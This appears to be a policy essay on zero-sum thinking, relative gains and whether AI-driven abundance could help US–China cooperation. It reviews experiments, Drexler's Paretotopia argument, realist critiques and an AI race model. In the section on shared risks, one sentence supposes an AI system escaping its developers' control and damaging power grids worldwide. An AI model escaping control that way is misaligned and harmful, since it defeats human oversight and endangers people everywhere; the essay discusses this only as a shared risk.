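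Reassuring people about their own side's strengths could also make the asymmetry disappear. For Americans, this meant affirming that the United States had the advantage over China. This remedy is awkward when both countries want reassurance. Each may have strengths of its own, but a message that reassures Americans by putting them ahead is likely to have the opposite effect on Chinese readers. Such reassurance also addresses people's sense of their country's standing, not how much wealth there is to share.

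### Expecting the worst of the other side

Two people who both see room for a deal can still fail to make one if each thinks the other sees the situation as zero-sum. In 12 studies with 2,615 participants, Yang, Liu and Chen (2025, *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs*) found that people consistently overestimated how zero-sum other people's beliefs were. This seems to be mainly because they assumed others were purely self-interested. The overestimate made people cooperate less, both in abstract games and in more everyday situations.

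In a game from *War or Peace?* (2017), two strangers at separate computers each have 30 seconds to decide whether to press a red button. If neither does, both receive $14. If one presses first, that player receives $12 and the other gets nothing, with no chance to retaliate. Pressing costs $2, so a player who cares only about money has no reason to press unless the other might. But waiting pays $14 only if the other player waits too, and pressing immediately makes $12 fairly certain. Pressing immediately therefore pays more on average once a player thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the other will press.

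Both players can therefore want the $14, know that cooperation pays best, and still attack each other. Suppose each player believes there is a one in three chance that the other will press, when the real chance is one in ten. Both then press to protect themselves. This confirms what each feared, so neither learns that the fear was exaggerated. Correcting the players' beliefs about each other would help, even if neither player's own view of the game changed. Yang and colleagues suggest doing this by telling people what others actually think.

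In *War or Peace?*, 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students played for real money against an anonymous player from each country, represented only by a flag. Americans expected about half of the players from every country to attack, far above the one-in-seven threshold. Chinese students expected 46 percent of Americans to attack, but only 34 percent of other Chinese. Participants often attacked less than they expected foreigners to, which fits the idea that people overestimate each other's hostility. But Japanese students attacked Chinese players more than they expected Chinese players to attack them.

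Chinese students attacked American players 12 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese, and Japanese students attacked Chinese players 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese. American students attacked players of every nationality about equally. Students with gloomier views of relations between the countries also attacked more, but the evidence for this is patchy. The researchers asked about competition, optimism and the likelihood of war, and a different one of the three predicted attacks in each country, so some of these links could be due to chance.

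The game also tested participants' motives. After pressing the red button, they could switch to a blue one that left both players with $12. Both buttons cost the person pressing them the same amount, so the only reason to stay with red was to make the other player lose everything. In all three countries more than half switched, whatever the other player's nationality. Chinese and Japanese students were most likely to stay with red when they faced each other, but only 15 percent of all the Chinese participants and 24 percent of all the Japanese participants did.

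In a second experiment, 127 American adults first watched one of two short CNN interviews about economic relations with China, either a more positive one with former Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson or a more negative one with former banker Peter Kiernan. After the negative interview, participants attacked Chinese players 13 points more often than Japanese players. After the positive one, the gap was 3 points, which could easily be chance.

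Nobody watched a neutral video, so the study can't really show that the positive interview reduced attacks on Chinese players, as the researchers conclude. The negative interview may have caused the whole difference by increasing attacks. The test of whether the gap differed between the two interviews also narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.067, where the standard is below 0.05). Still, participants were playing for small sums of real money, so their choices to attack are better evidence than survey answers of how people treat someone from a rival country.

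### Distrusting a policy because others like it

People can reject a positive-sum policy without holding any mistaken belief. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how this can happen in elections where some voters know more than others about who will benefit.

Imagine a country with three regions, north, south and west, and a trade agreement that will make two of them richer by 10 and the third poorer by 15. A voter in the north doesn't know which region will lose. Her region has a two-in-three chance of gaining, so the agreement is worth 10 × 2/3 − 15 × 1/3 to her on average, or about +1.7, and she supports it. Then she hears that voters in the south, who have looked into the details, strongly support it. She infers that the south will gain, which leaves only one other winner and lowers her region's chance to one in two.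 The agreement is now worth 10 × 1/2 − 15 × 1/2 to her on average, or −2.5, so the south's support leads her to vote against it.

She can reach this conclusion without hearing about the south. Her vote changes the result only if the other voters are evenly split, which means some of them have found a reason to vote yes. If their reason is that they know they will gain, their support is bad news for her. When enough uninformed voters reason like this, the agreement fails, even though it would make the country richer by 5 overall and benefit two of the three regions. Ali and colleagues prove that this kind of zero-sum thinking decides elections only under what they call "adverse correlation", which roughly means that good news for others is bad news for oneself. If the agreement would either enrich all three regions or harm all three, enthusiasm in the south would be a good sign.

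The model describes voters within one country, and we can't use it to measure how often real people think this way. But the reasoning extends naturally to rival countries. An American who sees the Chinese government push for an AI agreement might suspect that it has found details that favor China. Hearing that AI will create enormous wealth wouldn't remove her suspicion unless she also believed that a gain for one country comes with a gain for the other.

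### When both countries gain and the rival gains more

Some people accept that trade benefits both countries but still dislike it because the other country benefits more. Political scientists study this by varying who gains and by how much. Suppose voters can choose among three policies. The first gives their country 3 points and its partner 5, the second gives their country 4 and the partner 3, and the third gives their country 2 while the partner loses 2. People who want the largest total will choose the first. People who care only about their own country will choose the second, and people who mainly want to be ahead will choose the third, even though their own country gains the least from it.

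For *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Mutz and Kim ran a survey experiment that varied whether Americans, people in the partner country or both would gain or lose from a trade policy. American respondents generally chose what was best for Americans over what produced the largest total gain, especially if they had a strong sense of national superiority. Favoring one's own country isn't a zero-sum belief, but some respondents, who saw the countries as competitors, preferred policies under which the United States gained and the partner lost to policies under which both gained.

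Indifference to people in other countries can look like a wish to harm them. Political Science Now's *In New APSR Article, Political Scientists Ask How Much Is One American* describes later research by Mutz and Lee, in which Americans preferred a policy that gained one American job for every 1,000 foreign jobs lost to one that lost one American job for every 1,000 foreign jobs gained. Canadians were less extreme: for them, about ten new foreign jobs made up for one lost at home. A person who counts American jobs and ignores all others would answer the same way the Americans did. To detect a wish to be ahead, an experiment has to keep the home country's gain fixed while the partner's changes, or ask people to give something up.

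Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, found that when both countries gained, Americans preferred outcomes in which the United States gained more than China. Concern about relative gains was strongest when the partner was China, but it disappeared when the United States gained and the other country lost. This suggests that the concern did not come from enjoying a rival's losses, because people who enjoy them should want the widest possible gap in that case too.

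### The same forecast in two countries

The preference for gaining more than China might reflect fear of what China could do with its gains, or just national pride. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022) reports an experiment that changed people's expectations about the balance of power. It surveyed 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese people between November 2020 and February 2021. Everyone read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country. Some also saw a chart of both countries' economies from 2000 to 2030, in which either their own country pulled further ahead or the partner overtook it. Most versions didn't name the partner, but one group of Americans read that China would overtake the United States, and one group of Chinese respondents read the same forecast with the United States as the partner.

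The table shows average support for the agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| What respondents read | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Own country will pull ahead of an unnamed partner | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| An unnamed partner will overtake own country | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| China will overtake the United States | 0.1 | About 0.6 |

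Nguyen and colleagues report the largest American change as an 86 percent drop in support. This figure exaggerates the change because it depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the average would fall from 3.7 to 3.1, a drop of 16 percent. A fall of 0.6 on a five-point scale is still large for one short text and a chart, and it brings the average close to neutral. The researchers also left out people who answered "don't know", who made up 27 percent of the Americans and 8 percent of the Chinese. If the forecast affected who felt able to answer, the comparisons would be slightly off.

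The forecast of decline lowered support even when the partner country was not named. Some American participants (18 percent) said they had thought of China anyway, but excluding them barely changed the results. People can therefore dislike being overtaken without having a particular rival in mind. Naming China made the effect larger, but the study cannot show how much of the difference comes from hostility to China, because no group of Americans read that the United States would stay ahead of it.

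Respondents in both the United States and China became less willing to trade after reading that China would overtake the United States. The forecast should have reassured the Chinese respondents, but their support for trade fell to its lowest level, which fear of decline cannot explain. Nguyen and colleagues think the drop reflects hesitation about trading with the United States during a period of tension, since the trade war between the two countries had begun in 2018.

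Personal economic harm explains only part of the American reaction. Earlier research found that communities whose firms competed with Chinese imports lost jobs and wages. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people in places with high Chinese imports reacted more strongly, with average support falling from 0.82 to about zero when the forecast named China. But people in places with few Chinese imports also reacted strongly. People of every political leaning did too, though the forecast about China affected Republicans and independents more than Democrats.

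Respondents also said how they expected their country to fare in the international order over the next ten years. The researchers estimate that this expectation accounts for 97 percent of the difference between Americans who read the rising forecast and those who read the declining one, and 63 percent of the difference among Chinese respondents. These figures are less precise than they look, because the researchers assigned the forecasts at random but not the expectations. An American who has just read that the country will decline is naturally more likely to say that it will do badly. The answers suggest that people were worried about their own country's future, but not whether they were worried about prosperity, influence or war.

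### The rival's gain, unfairness or danger

Simply disliking a rival's success seems to be the least common motive. Most people who attacked in the red-button game chose to protect themselves without ruining the other player when they had that option. Yeung and Quek's respondents stopped caring about the size of their lead if the other country was losing anyway. Mutz and Kim found some Americans who preferred a policy that hurt the partner country to one that helped both, so the motive exists. But those Americans may also have seen the harm as a way to keep a competitor weak.

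Unfairness is harder to rule out, because none of these experiments cleanly separates it from the other explanations. Nguyen and colleagues cite several studies in which people generally disliked unequal gains from trade. But people who object to inequality itself should also object when their own side gets more, and Yeung and Quek found that Americans preferred to gain more than China. People's sense of fairness might be one-sided, so that they believe they deserve the larger share or that the rival has cheated. The CNN experiment gives this some support. Anger about China's rise helped to explain the attacks on Chinese players, while distrust of the Chinese people and government did not, and the researchers suggest that some Americans may see China's rise as morally wrong. That kind of anger does not fit well with their main conclusion that fear drove the attacks.

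The best-supported explanation is danger, which includes both what a rival might do and what one's own country might lose. Threat strengthens the belief that others gain at one's expense, reassurance removes the asymmetry, and people in the red-button game attack mostly to defend themselves. The forecasts of decline also support this explanation for Americans, but less clearly for Chinese respondents, who turned against an agreement with a country they expected to overtake.

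None of these experiments was about AI, and most concerned trade or small sums of money. If people react to AI similarly, arguing that it can make every country richer may address an objection that many of them don't have. An American who fears a stronger China can accept that argument and become more worried, because a richer China could afford a larger army.

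## When abundance makes cooperation worthwhile and when rivalry remains

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since at least 2018 that rivals might do better by sharing than by fighting, provided there is enough to share. That might include an American who worries that a richer China could afford a larger army. His argument is about what would be sensible for rivals to do, so it could be right even if most people's first reaction is zero-sum. Political scientists had been debating the main objection since the 1980s.

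### Drexler's case for sharing

In the conference talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked how rivals should behave if advanced AI were about to multiply the world's resources by a thousand. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler uses "Paretotopia" to describe outcomes in which every party gains enormously.

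Suppose two parties each hold half of one unit of resources. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of the new total, the other drops from 0.5 units to 0.15 and has a strong reason to resist. If the total grows a thousandfold and is split the same way, the party with the smaller share gets 100 units, which is 200 times what it started with.

Taking most of the resources also adds proportionally less to a party's gains when growth is large. Drexler assumes that utility, meaning how much a party values what it has, rises with the logarithm of its resources, so each doubling is worth as much as the one before. After 50 percent growth, an equal split would then give a party only 41 percent of the extra utility it would get from taking nine tenths. After thousandfold growth, it would give the party 92 percent. Because "greed brings risk", as Drexler puts it, a party that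 tries to take more than an equal share is likely to provoke a fight over resources it hardly needs.

A later essay with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), adds the condition that decision-makers must see the whole expansion in advance and treat it as a single choice. The world economy has typically grown by about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes two centuries, so no government has ever had to plan for one.

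### When fighting for everything pays

A small model shows how much the argument depends on each assumption. Two sides hold 1 unit each, and the total is about to become M. They can split it equally, or one can fight for all of it. A side that fights gets M if it wins and keeps its 1 unit if it loses.

With logarithmic utility, an equal share is worth ln(M/2). Let p be the chance of losing a fight. Losing is worth ln(1), which is zero, so fighting is worth (1 − p) × ln(M) on average. Fighting is better only if p is below ln(2)/ln(M).

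| New total (M) | Equal share | Fighting pays if the chance of losing is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no growth) | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 63% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 5% |

With no growth, a side has nothing to lose by fighting, because sharing leaves it with exactly what a loser keeps. Two evenly matched sides should prefer to share once M is above 4. When M is 1,000, they should accept even very unequal terms, because either side would do better with 3.2 percent of the total than with an even chance of getting everything. Many agreements are then possible, but each side might still hold out for better terms.

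Much of this result depends on assuming logarithmic utility, which means each added unit of resources is worth less than the last. If a side instead values every unit equally, it should fight at M = 4 whenever its chance of losing is below 67 percent, and at M = 1,000 whenever that chance is below about 50 percent. That limit never falls below 50 percent, however large the growth. A person's enjoyment of money probably levels off, but a government that wants resources to build more weapons than its rival may keep valuing each added unit as much as the last.

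The model also makes fighting look more attractive than it is, since real wars destroy things. If the loser keeps only a tenth of a unit, the limit falls from 50 to 19 percent at M = 4, but only from 10 to 7.5 percent at M = 1,000. The prospect of a ruinous war is therefore a good reason to share even without much growth, and some of the apparent effect of abundance may come from fear of war.

A side that is confident of winning needs a much larger total before sharing is better for it. M must be above 2^(1/p), where p is the side's chance of losing. If p is 10 percent, M must be above about 1,000, and if p is 5 percent, above about a million. If p is 1 percent, M must be above about 10^30, a total no economy will supply.

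The condition about a single choice is essential. Suppose the thousandfold growth arrives as 17 rounds of 50 percent, and governments look only one round ahead. Each round then matches the M = 3 row, because on a logarithmic scale a 50 percent gain is worth the same to the rich as to the poor. An evenly matched side is therefore tempted to fight in each round, although both sides would choose to share if they considered all 17 rounds together. In a 2024 essay, Drexler doubts that a logarithm describes how people value such large gains. Most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than about receiving $200 million rather than $100 million. If so, the case for sharing is stronger than the table suggests, but only for someone who considers the whole increase from today's level.

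### The objection from relative gains

The hope that growth will end quarrels over shares predates AI. In 1968 the political scientist Ernst Haas reported a view of Western Europe in which governments argued less about their slices of the pie and "increasingly over the means for increasing the overall size of the pastry". By the 1980s, scholars known as neoliberal institutionalists held a more careful version of this hope. They accepted that states live in anarchy, with no higher authority to enforce agreements, but thought that institutions and repeated dealings could still make cooperation worthwhile.

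Institutionalists' favorite illustration was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), describes a version in which two players lose 15 each if they cheat each other for three rounds, but only 3 each if they cooperate. The post concedes that institutionalists can't use such a simple game to dismiss worries about relative gains. The players finish level in both cases, so neither has a lead for the other to worry about.

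In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, the realist political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988) argued that institutionalists had misread realism and so underestimated how difficult anarchy makes cooperation. In his view, cheating is only one of the obstacles. A state may also refuse an agreement that everyone would keep, because its partner would gain more and might later use the difference against it. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, remarked that Grieco's article must already be among the most cited of recent years in its field.

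The abundance argument is weaker when a side minds being behind its rival. Suppose a side values its own gain minus k times its rival's lead, where k is how much it minds being behind. An accord would give it 60 and its rival 80, while each would get 40 without one. The accord is then worth 60 − 20k to this side and refusing is worth 40, so it accepts if k is below 1 and refuses if k is above 1.

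Now suppose AI multiplies both sides' gains from the accord by M. The side gets 60M but trails by 20M, so it accepts only if k is at most 3 − 2/M. That limit is 2 when M is 2, 2.8 when M is 10, and 2.998 when M is 1,000. A side with a k of exactly 3 values the accord at zero however large M becomes, because its rival's growing lead cancels its own growing gain. Changing the split works immediately. If each side gets 70, neither leads, so a side with any k accepts. Even moving 6 units from the rival is enough for a side with a k of 3, which then has 66 against 74 and values the accord at 42.

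This result has a hidden assumption of its own, which is that the side minds the gap in units. It might mind the ratio instead. A rival with 80,000 to one's own 60,000 is ahead by a thousand times as many units as a rival with 80 to 60, but in both cases it has a third more. If a side values the logarithm of what it has, minus k times the logarithm of that ratio, the lead stays the same size while the gain keeps growing. A side with a k of 3 then accepts once M passes about 1.6, and enough growth will satisfy a side with any k. (The two versions of k are on different scales, so the comparison shows only whether growth can ever be enough.)

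Drexler and his realist critics disagree partly about how to measure a lead. If a country's power to threaten its neighbor depends on how many times richer it is, growth at a fixed ratio makes everyone better off without adding danger. If that power depends on the amount of spare resources it can turn into missiles or drones, growth at a fixed ratio makes it more threatening. Neither measure seems right for every kind of weapon.

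Caring about relative gains can also be a reason to sign. Suppose a side expects to lose the race, finishing with 40 while its rival gets 70. Refusing the accord is then worth 40 − 30k to that side, while signing is worth 60 − 20k, which is higher for any k. The more this side minds being behind, the more it should want the accord. A rival that expects to win and cares about its lead may hesitate, because signing would shrink that lead. It will sign only if its k is below 1. If both sides expect to win, both may refuse.

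### When such concerns block agreement

Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* was one of two well-known replies to Grieco published in 1991. It showed that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more of them. This concern also matters less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma in absolute terms.

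Adding a third country to the example above gives a rough idea of why the number of countries matters. This country stays outside the accord and ends up with 40. The side that signs is now 20 behind its rival but 20 ahead of the third country. If it cares equally about both gaps, they cancel, and it accepts the accord whatever the value of its k. A country loses more by refusing to trade with a rival when other countries are trading and growing.

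Involving more states does less to reduce concerns about relative gains in AI if the United States and China mainly watch each other. Snidal allows that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are central. An American official who cares much more about gaining on China than about losing ground to Brazil will treat an agreement much like one between two states, however many countries sign it. Mosher (2003) also challenged Snidal's general result in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, arguing that it rests on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions.

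Robert Powell (1991) replied differently in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, with a model that explains states' concern for relative gains by the constraints they face, without assuming that they simply like being ahead. The important constraint is how much a state loses by using force. If the losses are small enough for a stronger state to gain by attacking, a partner's larger gain is a danger. But a state can let its partner gain more when fighting would be ruinous, because the partner has no good way to use the advantage.

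On this view k can differ between a country's relationships and change over time. It should be low between neighbors who would never fight, and it should rise if a new technology makes attack easier. Nuclear weapons presumably keep it lower between Washington and Beijing than it would otherwise be, since neither can attack the other without risking serious harm to itself. AI could undo that if it allowed one country to disable the other's weapons or networks before they were used. Sharing the gains from AI would then become more dangerous, even as AI made those gains larger.

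In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of answering it, and that Powell's model, though constructive, leaves out other reasons for caring about relative gains. Snidal replied with a proof that his result about the number of states does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell's approach seems more useful for AI because it replaces a dispute about what states are like with a question about how much the technology would let a country that is ahead do to one that is behind.

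### What countries share in AI and what they contest

Some AI risks threaten everyone in much the same way. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and damaged power grids around the world, Americans and Chinese would both suffer, whichever country had built it. An agreement that lowers this risk equally for both countries gives neither a lead, so neither has reason to worry about relative gains. Hotlines come closest to such an agreement. Shared safety standards are nearly as good in principle, but a standard that takes each country six months to meet hurts the leading country more if its lead is only six months.

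Scientific results are also easy to share, and one party can use them without leaving less for others. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives such non-rivalrous goods as one reason conflict over resources should fade. But sharing knowledge can do harm. The biology used to make a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen, so a government may withhold vaccine research for fear of misuse.

Other stakes stay contested however rich everyone becomes. Market shares always add up to 100 percent, though companies with smaller shares of a much larger market may still be satisfied. Only one country can be the leading AI power. Drexler suggested in 2018 that abundance could end poverty and still leave the rich on top, with billionaires building starships and the poorest people owning orbital spacecraft. That outcome would offer a comfortable life but do little for someone who wants to be first. The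 2024 essay acknowledges that status limits its argument and that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

Military advantage is the most serious case, because it can determine what happens to everything else. Countries currently face a security dilemma, in which weapons that one country buys for protection look aggressive to its neighbor, which then buys more. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggests that countries could use AI to build defenses that don't threaten anyone. He imagines AI systems competing in simulation to design attacks and defenses, after which countries would install early whatever defenses work with a wide margin of safety. They would then continuously monitor what potentially hostile actors are physically able to do, and security forces would step in before a threat matured.

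If that worked, one country's wealth would no longer endanger another, k would fall, and the logarithmic example would be a fair guide. But it would require the United States and China to accept inspection close enough to reveal their military capabilities, and to agree on who controls the force that responds. The report says its sketch raises more questions than it can explore. The abundance argument therefore depends on a security agreement that may be harder to reach than the economic one.

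### How rivalry can raise a risk that everyone bears

Shared and contested stakes are hard to separate, because competing over the contested ones can harm the shared ones. *Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first issued in 2013, models this as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus its safety. The team with the most progress wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster for everyone.

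The model measures rivalry as "enmity". A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its enmity if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, while at 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The other team can overtake by dropping its safety to just under 0.3. With an enmity of 1, it values losing at zero, so it prefers a nearly 30 percent chance of surviving its own victory. It therefore cuts its safety and wins. To prevent this, the leader must first cut its own safety to no more than its lead divided by the other team's enmity.

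| Enmity | Highest safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Neither team is reckless by nature, and both would be better off if both slowed down. At an enmity of 1, the leader wins but has only a 20 percent chance of surviving to benefit.

Abundance could help if the winner shares. Suppose the prize is 1,000 units, each team has 1 unit now, and a disaster would leave both no better off. If the winner keeps everything, a team gains nothing from its rival's victory and its enmity is 1. If the winner reliably gives the loser a tenth, the loser gets 100 units and the winner keeps 900. With logarithmic utility, that lowers enmity to about 0.32 and the chance of disaster from 80 to 38 percent. Even an unequal share can therefore be enough to stop teams from taking desperate risks, provided they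 believe they would receive it if they lost.

The model also gives some support to people who would rather win than cooperate. With enmity at 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent, about as much as sharing does. That is a reason to hold a rival back, for example by denying it chips, but only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety and the rival doesn't catch up. Trying to hold the rival back could also increase its enmity, which would raise the risk again.

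The researchers found that adding more teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. This is compatible with Snidal's result because the two concern different problems. In Snidal's, a country loses more by refusing a deal that creates wealth when more countries are involved. Here, teams compete for a single prize, and adding competitors makes it more likely that someone close behind will cut corners. They also found that risk rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much safety to sacrifice. An AI agreement that made countries reveal their progress without limiting the race could therefore increase the danger.

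The numbers are not forecasts, because the model assumes that one team takes the whole prize, safety always slows a team down, and teams judge the danger correctly. Companies also have a reason for caution that the model leaves out, since they lose customers when an unsafe product fails. A team that underestimates the danger would act less safely than the model predicts.

### Permanent leads and broken promises

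The danger of a rival's lead depends partly on how long it lasts. If Chinese laboratories could always catch up within a year or two, no American victory would be final, and the United States would have to treat China decently for fear of retaliation. Repeated dealings support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. If one side can win permanently, the other can no longer threaten to punish it later.

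Drexler's 2019 report accepts that a laboratory could open a wide gap over its nearest competitor by using AI to speed up its own AI research, and that a big enough gap in economic, military or hacking ability could be decisive. But the report distinguishes abilities that are enormous by present standards from abilities that nobody else has. Only the latter let one actor dominate, and whether anyone gets them depends partly on what others do in the meantime. Forethought's *Better Futures* is less reassuring. It argues that lasting path-dependence, in which early events fix the course of the distant future, is likely and could come soon, partly because AI will give people more control over what comes after them.

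The possibility of a permanent lead strengthens the arguments for both rivalry and sharing. It makes a rival's gain more dangerous, as realists would expect. It also makes losing worse, so a side that doesn't know who will win has a stronger reason to insure itself by agreeing to share. In the fighting model, an evenly matched side with 1,000 units at stake would give up nearly 97 percent of the total to avoid the risk of losing.

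The insurance works only if the winner keeps its promise to share. Grieco's article quotes another political scientist, Charles Lipson, who contrasts contracts inside a country, which a government enforces, with agreements between countries, where "the absence of reliable guarantees" is a major obstacle. The fighting model can include the risk of a broken promise. Suppose a side stands aside in return for half of the total later, and ends up with only its original unit if the promise is broken. If it would otherwise have an even chance of winning a fight, then at M = 4 it needs to be certain that the promise will be kept. At M = 1,000 it needs to be 56 percent sure, and at a million, 53 percent.

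Abundance thus makes up for only some distrust. However large the total grows, a side has reason to cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the promise will be kept is higher than its own chance of winning the fight. Governments could reduce the trust required by sharing the wealth in installments as it arrives, so that a side that cheats loses later cooperation. They could also give each side control of something the other needs, such as chips or electricity. Both methods work only if the side that falls behind can still hurt the one ahead.

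Timing makes cooperation harder. Drexler expects officials to take thousandfold growth seriously only when AI is visibly about to deliver it, and wants unofficial talks to have draft agreements ready for that moment. But by then it may also be clear who is ahead. A government that puts its chance of losing at 50 percent should share once M passes 4, while one that puts it at 5 percent should hold out until M passes a million. The best time for an agreement is therefore while both sides are unsure who will win, even though the wealth they would be sharing is still only a forecast at that point. Many people may not believe such a forecast at all.

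## Whether messages can reduce zero-sum thinking

A government that wants its citizens to feel less threatened by another country's success could raise their incomes, tell them that growth is coming, or explain what each side gains from a particular exchange. Evidence for one of these approaches is easy to mistake for evidence for another. People who grew up during fast growth hold slightly weaker zero-sum beliefs, but this doesn't show that a growth forecast would have the same effect, since reading one doesn't make anyone richer. Reminding people that someone who bought a shirt wanted it helps them see that both buyer and seller gained, but they learn nothing from it about the economy. People can also expect the economy to grow and still think that the other side will cheat them in a particular deal.

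The most informative experiment used a prime, so it tests none of these directly.

### What a short prime did to donations

*Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders* (Balietti and Marino-Fages, 2026) asked 2,116 UK adults in August 2024 to recall an experience from their education or working life. Half described a time when someone could succeed only if someone else lost out, and half described a time when several people could succeed without harming each other. Many wrote about job interviews and promotions. One participant could think only of promotions, but added that the unsuccessful applicants "did not really lose out" because they kept their posts and salaries.

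Participants then imagined being a neighborhood leader, the head of a successful technology firm and an official in a country with a trade advantage. For each role, they chose actions from a list. Both groups faced the same situations, but one group's lists presented the situations as contests, while the other group's lists presented them as chances for mutual gain.

Next, everyone rated statements adapted from the Belief in a Zero-Sum Game scale. The zero-sum group scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on an index of six statements. That standard deviation is for answers to a single statement, and averages of several statements vary less. Judging by the test statistic in the paper, the shift was nearer 0.4 standard deviations of the index itself. Four of the six statements were about wealth, so the result is better evidence about beliefs on rich and poor than about a general mindset.

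Participants also received a £1 bonus, which they could keep or share with one of four charities that fight poverty abroad. They then answered policy questions on ten-point scales. The table covers the 1,050 people in this basic version of the experiment. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Positive-sum group | Difference in zero-sum group | Plausible range |
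|---|---|---|---|
| Gave anything to charity | 83% | −6.9 points | −11.8 to −2.0 |
| Average donation | 54p | −2.7p | −7.2p to +1.8p |
| Support for global redistribution | 5.9 | −0.15 | −0.44 to +0.14 |
| Support for an international body to redistribute income | 6.0 | −0.18 | −0.50 to +0.13 |
| Support for globalization | 6.9 | −0.19 | −0.42 to +0.04 |
| Support for migration from poorer countries | 4.9 | −0.12 | −0.38 to +0.15 |

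Only the first difference is reliable. The others all point the same way, but each could be due to chance. There was no separate question about trade, so globalization serves as a proxy. An earlier version of the paper, *Zero-Sum Views Reduce Support for Redistribution Across Borders*, reported that the prime also modestly lowered stated support. The later wording is better because the data are consistent with either no effect on policy views or a small one, perhaps up to half a point.

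Balietti and Marino-Fages suggest that the prime affected donations more than survey answers because only donating costs money. The order of the tasks could also explain the difference. People decided about the donation first, so the prime may have been wearing off by the time they reached the policy questions.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no unprimed control group. The researchers describe the result as zero-sum thinking reducing donations, but recalling shared success might have increased them instead. If the positive-sum memories caused the difference, similar messages might raise support for cooperation. If the zero-sum memories caused it, avoiding zero-sum talk would help, but positive-sum talk might add nothing.

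### When people learned how rich they were

The other half of the sample went through the same steps, but before the donation they also saw where their household ranked in the world's income distribution. Across the whole sample, 85 percent had placed themselves too low, and the average guess was more than 20 percentile points below the true position.

Here is the share who donated in each of the four groups, using the researchers' adjusted estimates.

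| | No information about rank | Information about rank |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-sum prime | 83% | 80% |
| Zero-sum prime | 76% | 81% |

Among people who knew their rank, the prime made almost no difference. Balietti and Marino-Fages think a sense of responsibility may explain this. Someone who believes that one person's gain is another's loss, and learns they are among the winners, may feel they owe something to the losers. If so, a zero-sum belief can make well-off people more generous, and a campaign against such beliefs could remove a reason to give.

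The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. The information narrowed the gap by raising giving about 4 points after the zero-sum prime and lowering it 3 points after the positive-sum one, though the drop could easily be chance. The test of whether the information changed the prime's effect gave a p-value of 0.032, which is only moderately convincing because the researchers looked at several outcomes.

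Giving to a charity is also very different from cooperating with a rival. The recipients were poor people abroad who could not use the money against the donor. A British person who feels responsible for them might not feel any responsibility toward the Chinese government.

### Why the survey correlation pointed the other way

Within each primed group, people with stronger zero-sum beliefs were more supportive of global redistribution, of an international body to carry it out, and of globalization, even after adjustment for age, education, political leaning and other characteristics. The experiment found that a zero-sum message led to less giving and found no sign of greater support for helping poor countries, although these correlations alone would have predicted an increase in support.

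The contradiction is slightly weaker than it sounds, because no single outcome had a reliable correlation in one direction and a reliable experimental effect in the other. The correlations were clear for stated views, while the prime's effect was clear for donations. But the correlation doesn't predict the donation result either, since zero-sum beliefs were almost unrelated to giving in the survey data, which would suggest that a prime should have no effect on donations.

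One likely reason is that the same score can reflect different ideas. A person who thinks rich countries got rich by exploiting poor ones will agree that the wealth of a few comes at the expense of many, and will also want some of the money sent back. People don't come to believe this by remembering a lost promotion. The memory may only make them more aware that giving money away leaves them with less. Balietti and Marino-Fages add that reverse causation or some unmeasured trait may also be involved.

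Suppose a survey finds that support for an AI treaty is 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in zero-sum belief. A message that lowers the belief by a quarter of a standard deviation can be expected to raise support by 2.5 points only if the belief causes the whole difference in support and the message changes the same kind of belief that the survey measured. The UK results give good reason to doubt both conditions, and the true effect could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

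The researchers also estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in zero-sum belief on their index cuts the chance of donating by 31 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the prime affected donations only through the beliefs they measured. Recalling a defeat might also have put people in a bad mood or made them feel poor, so the figure is too unreliable to use for forecasting.

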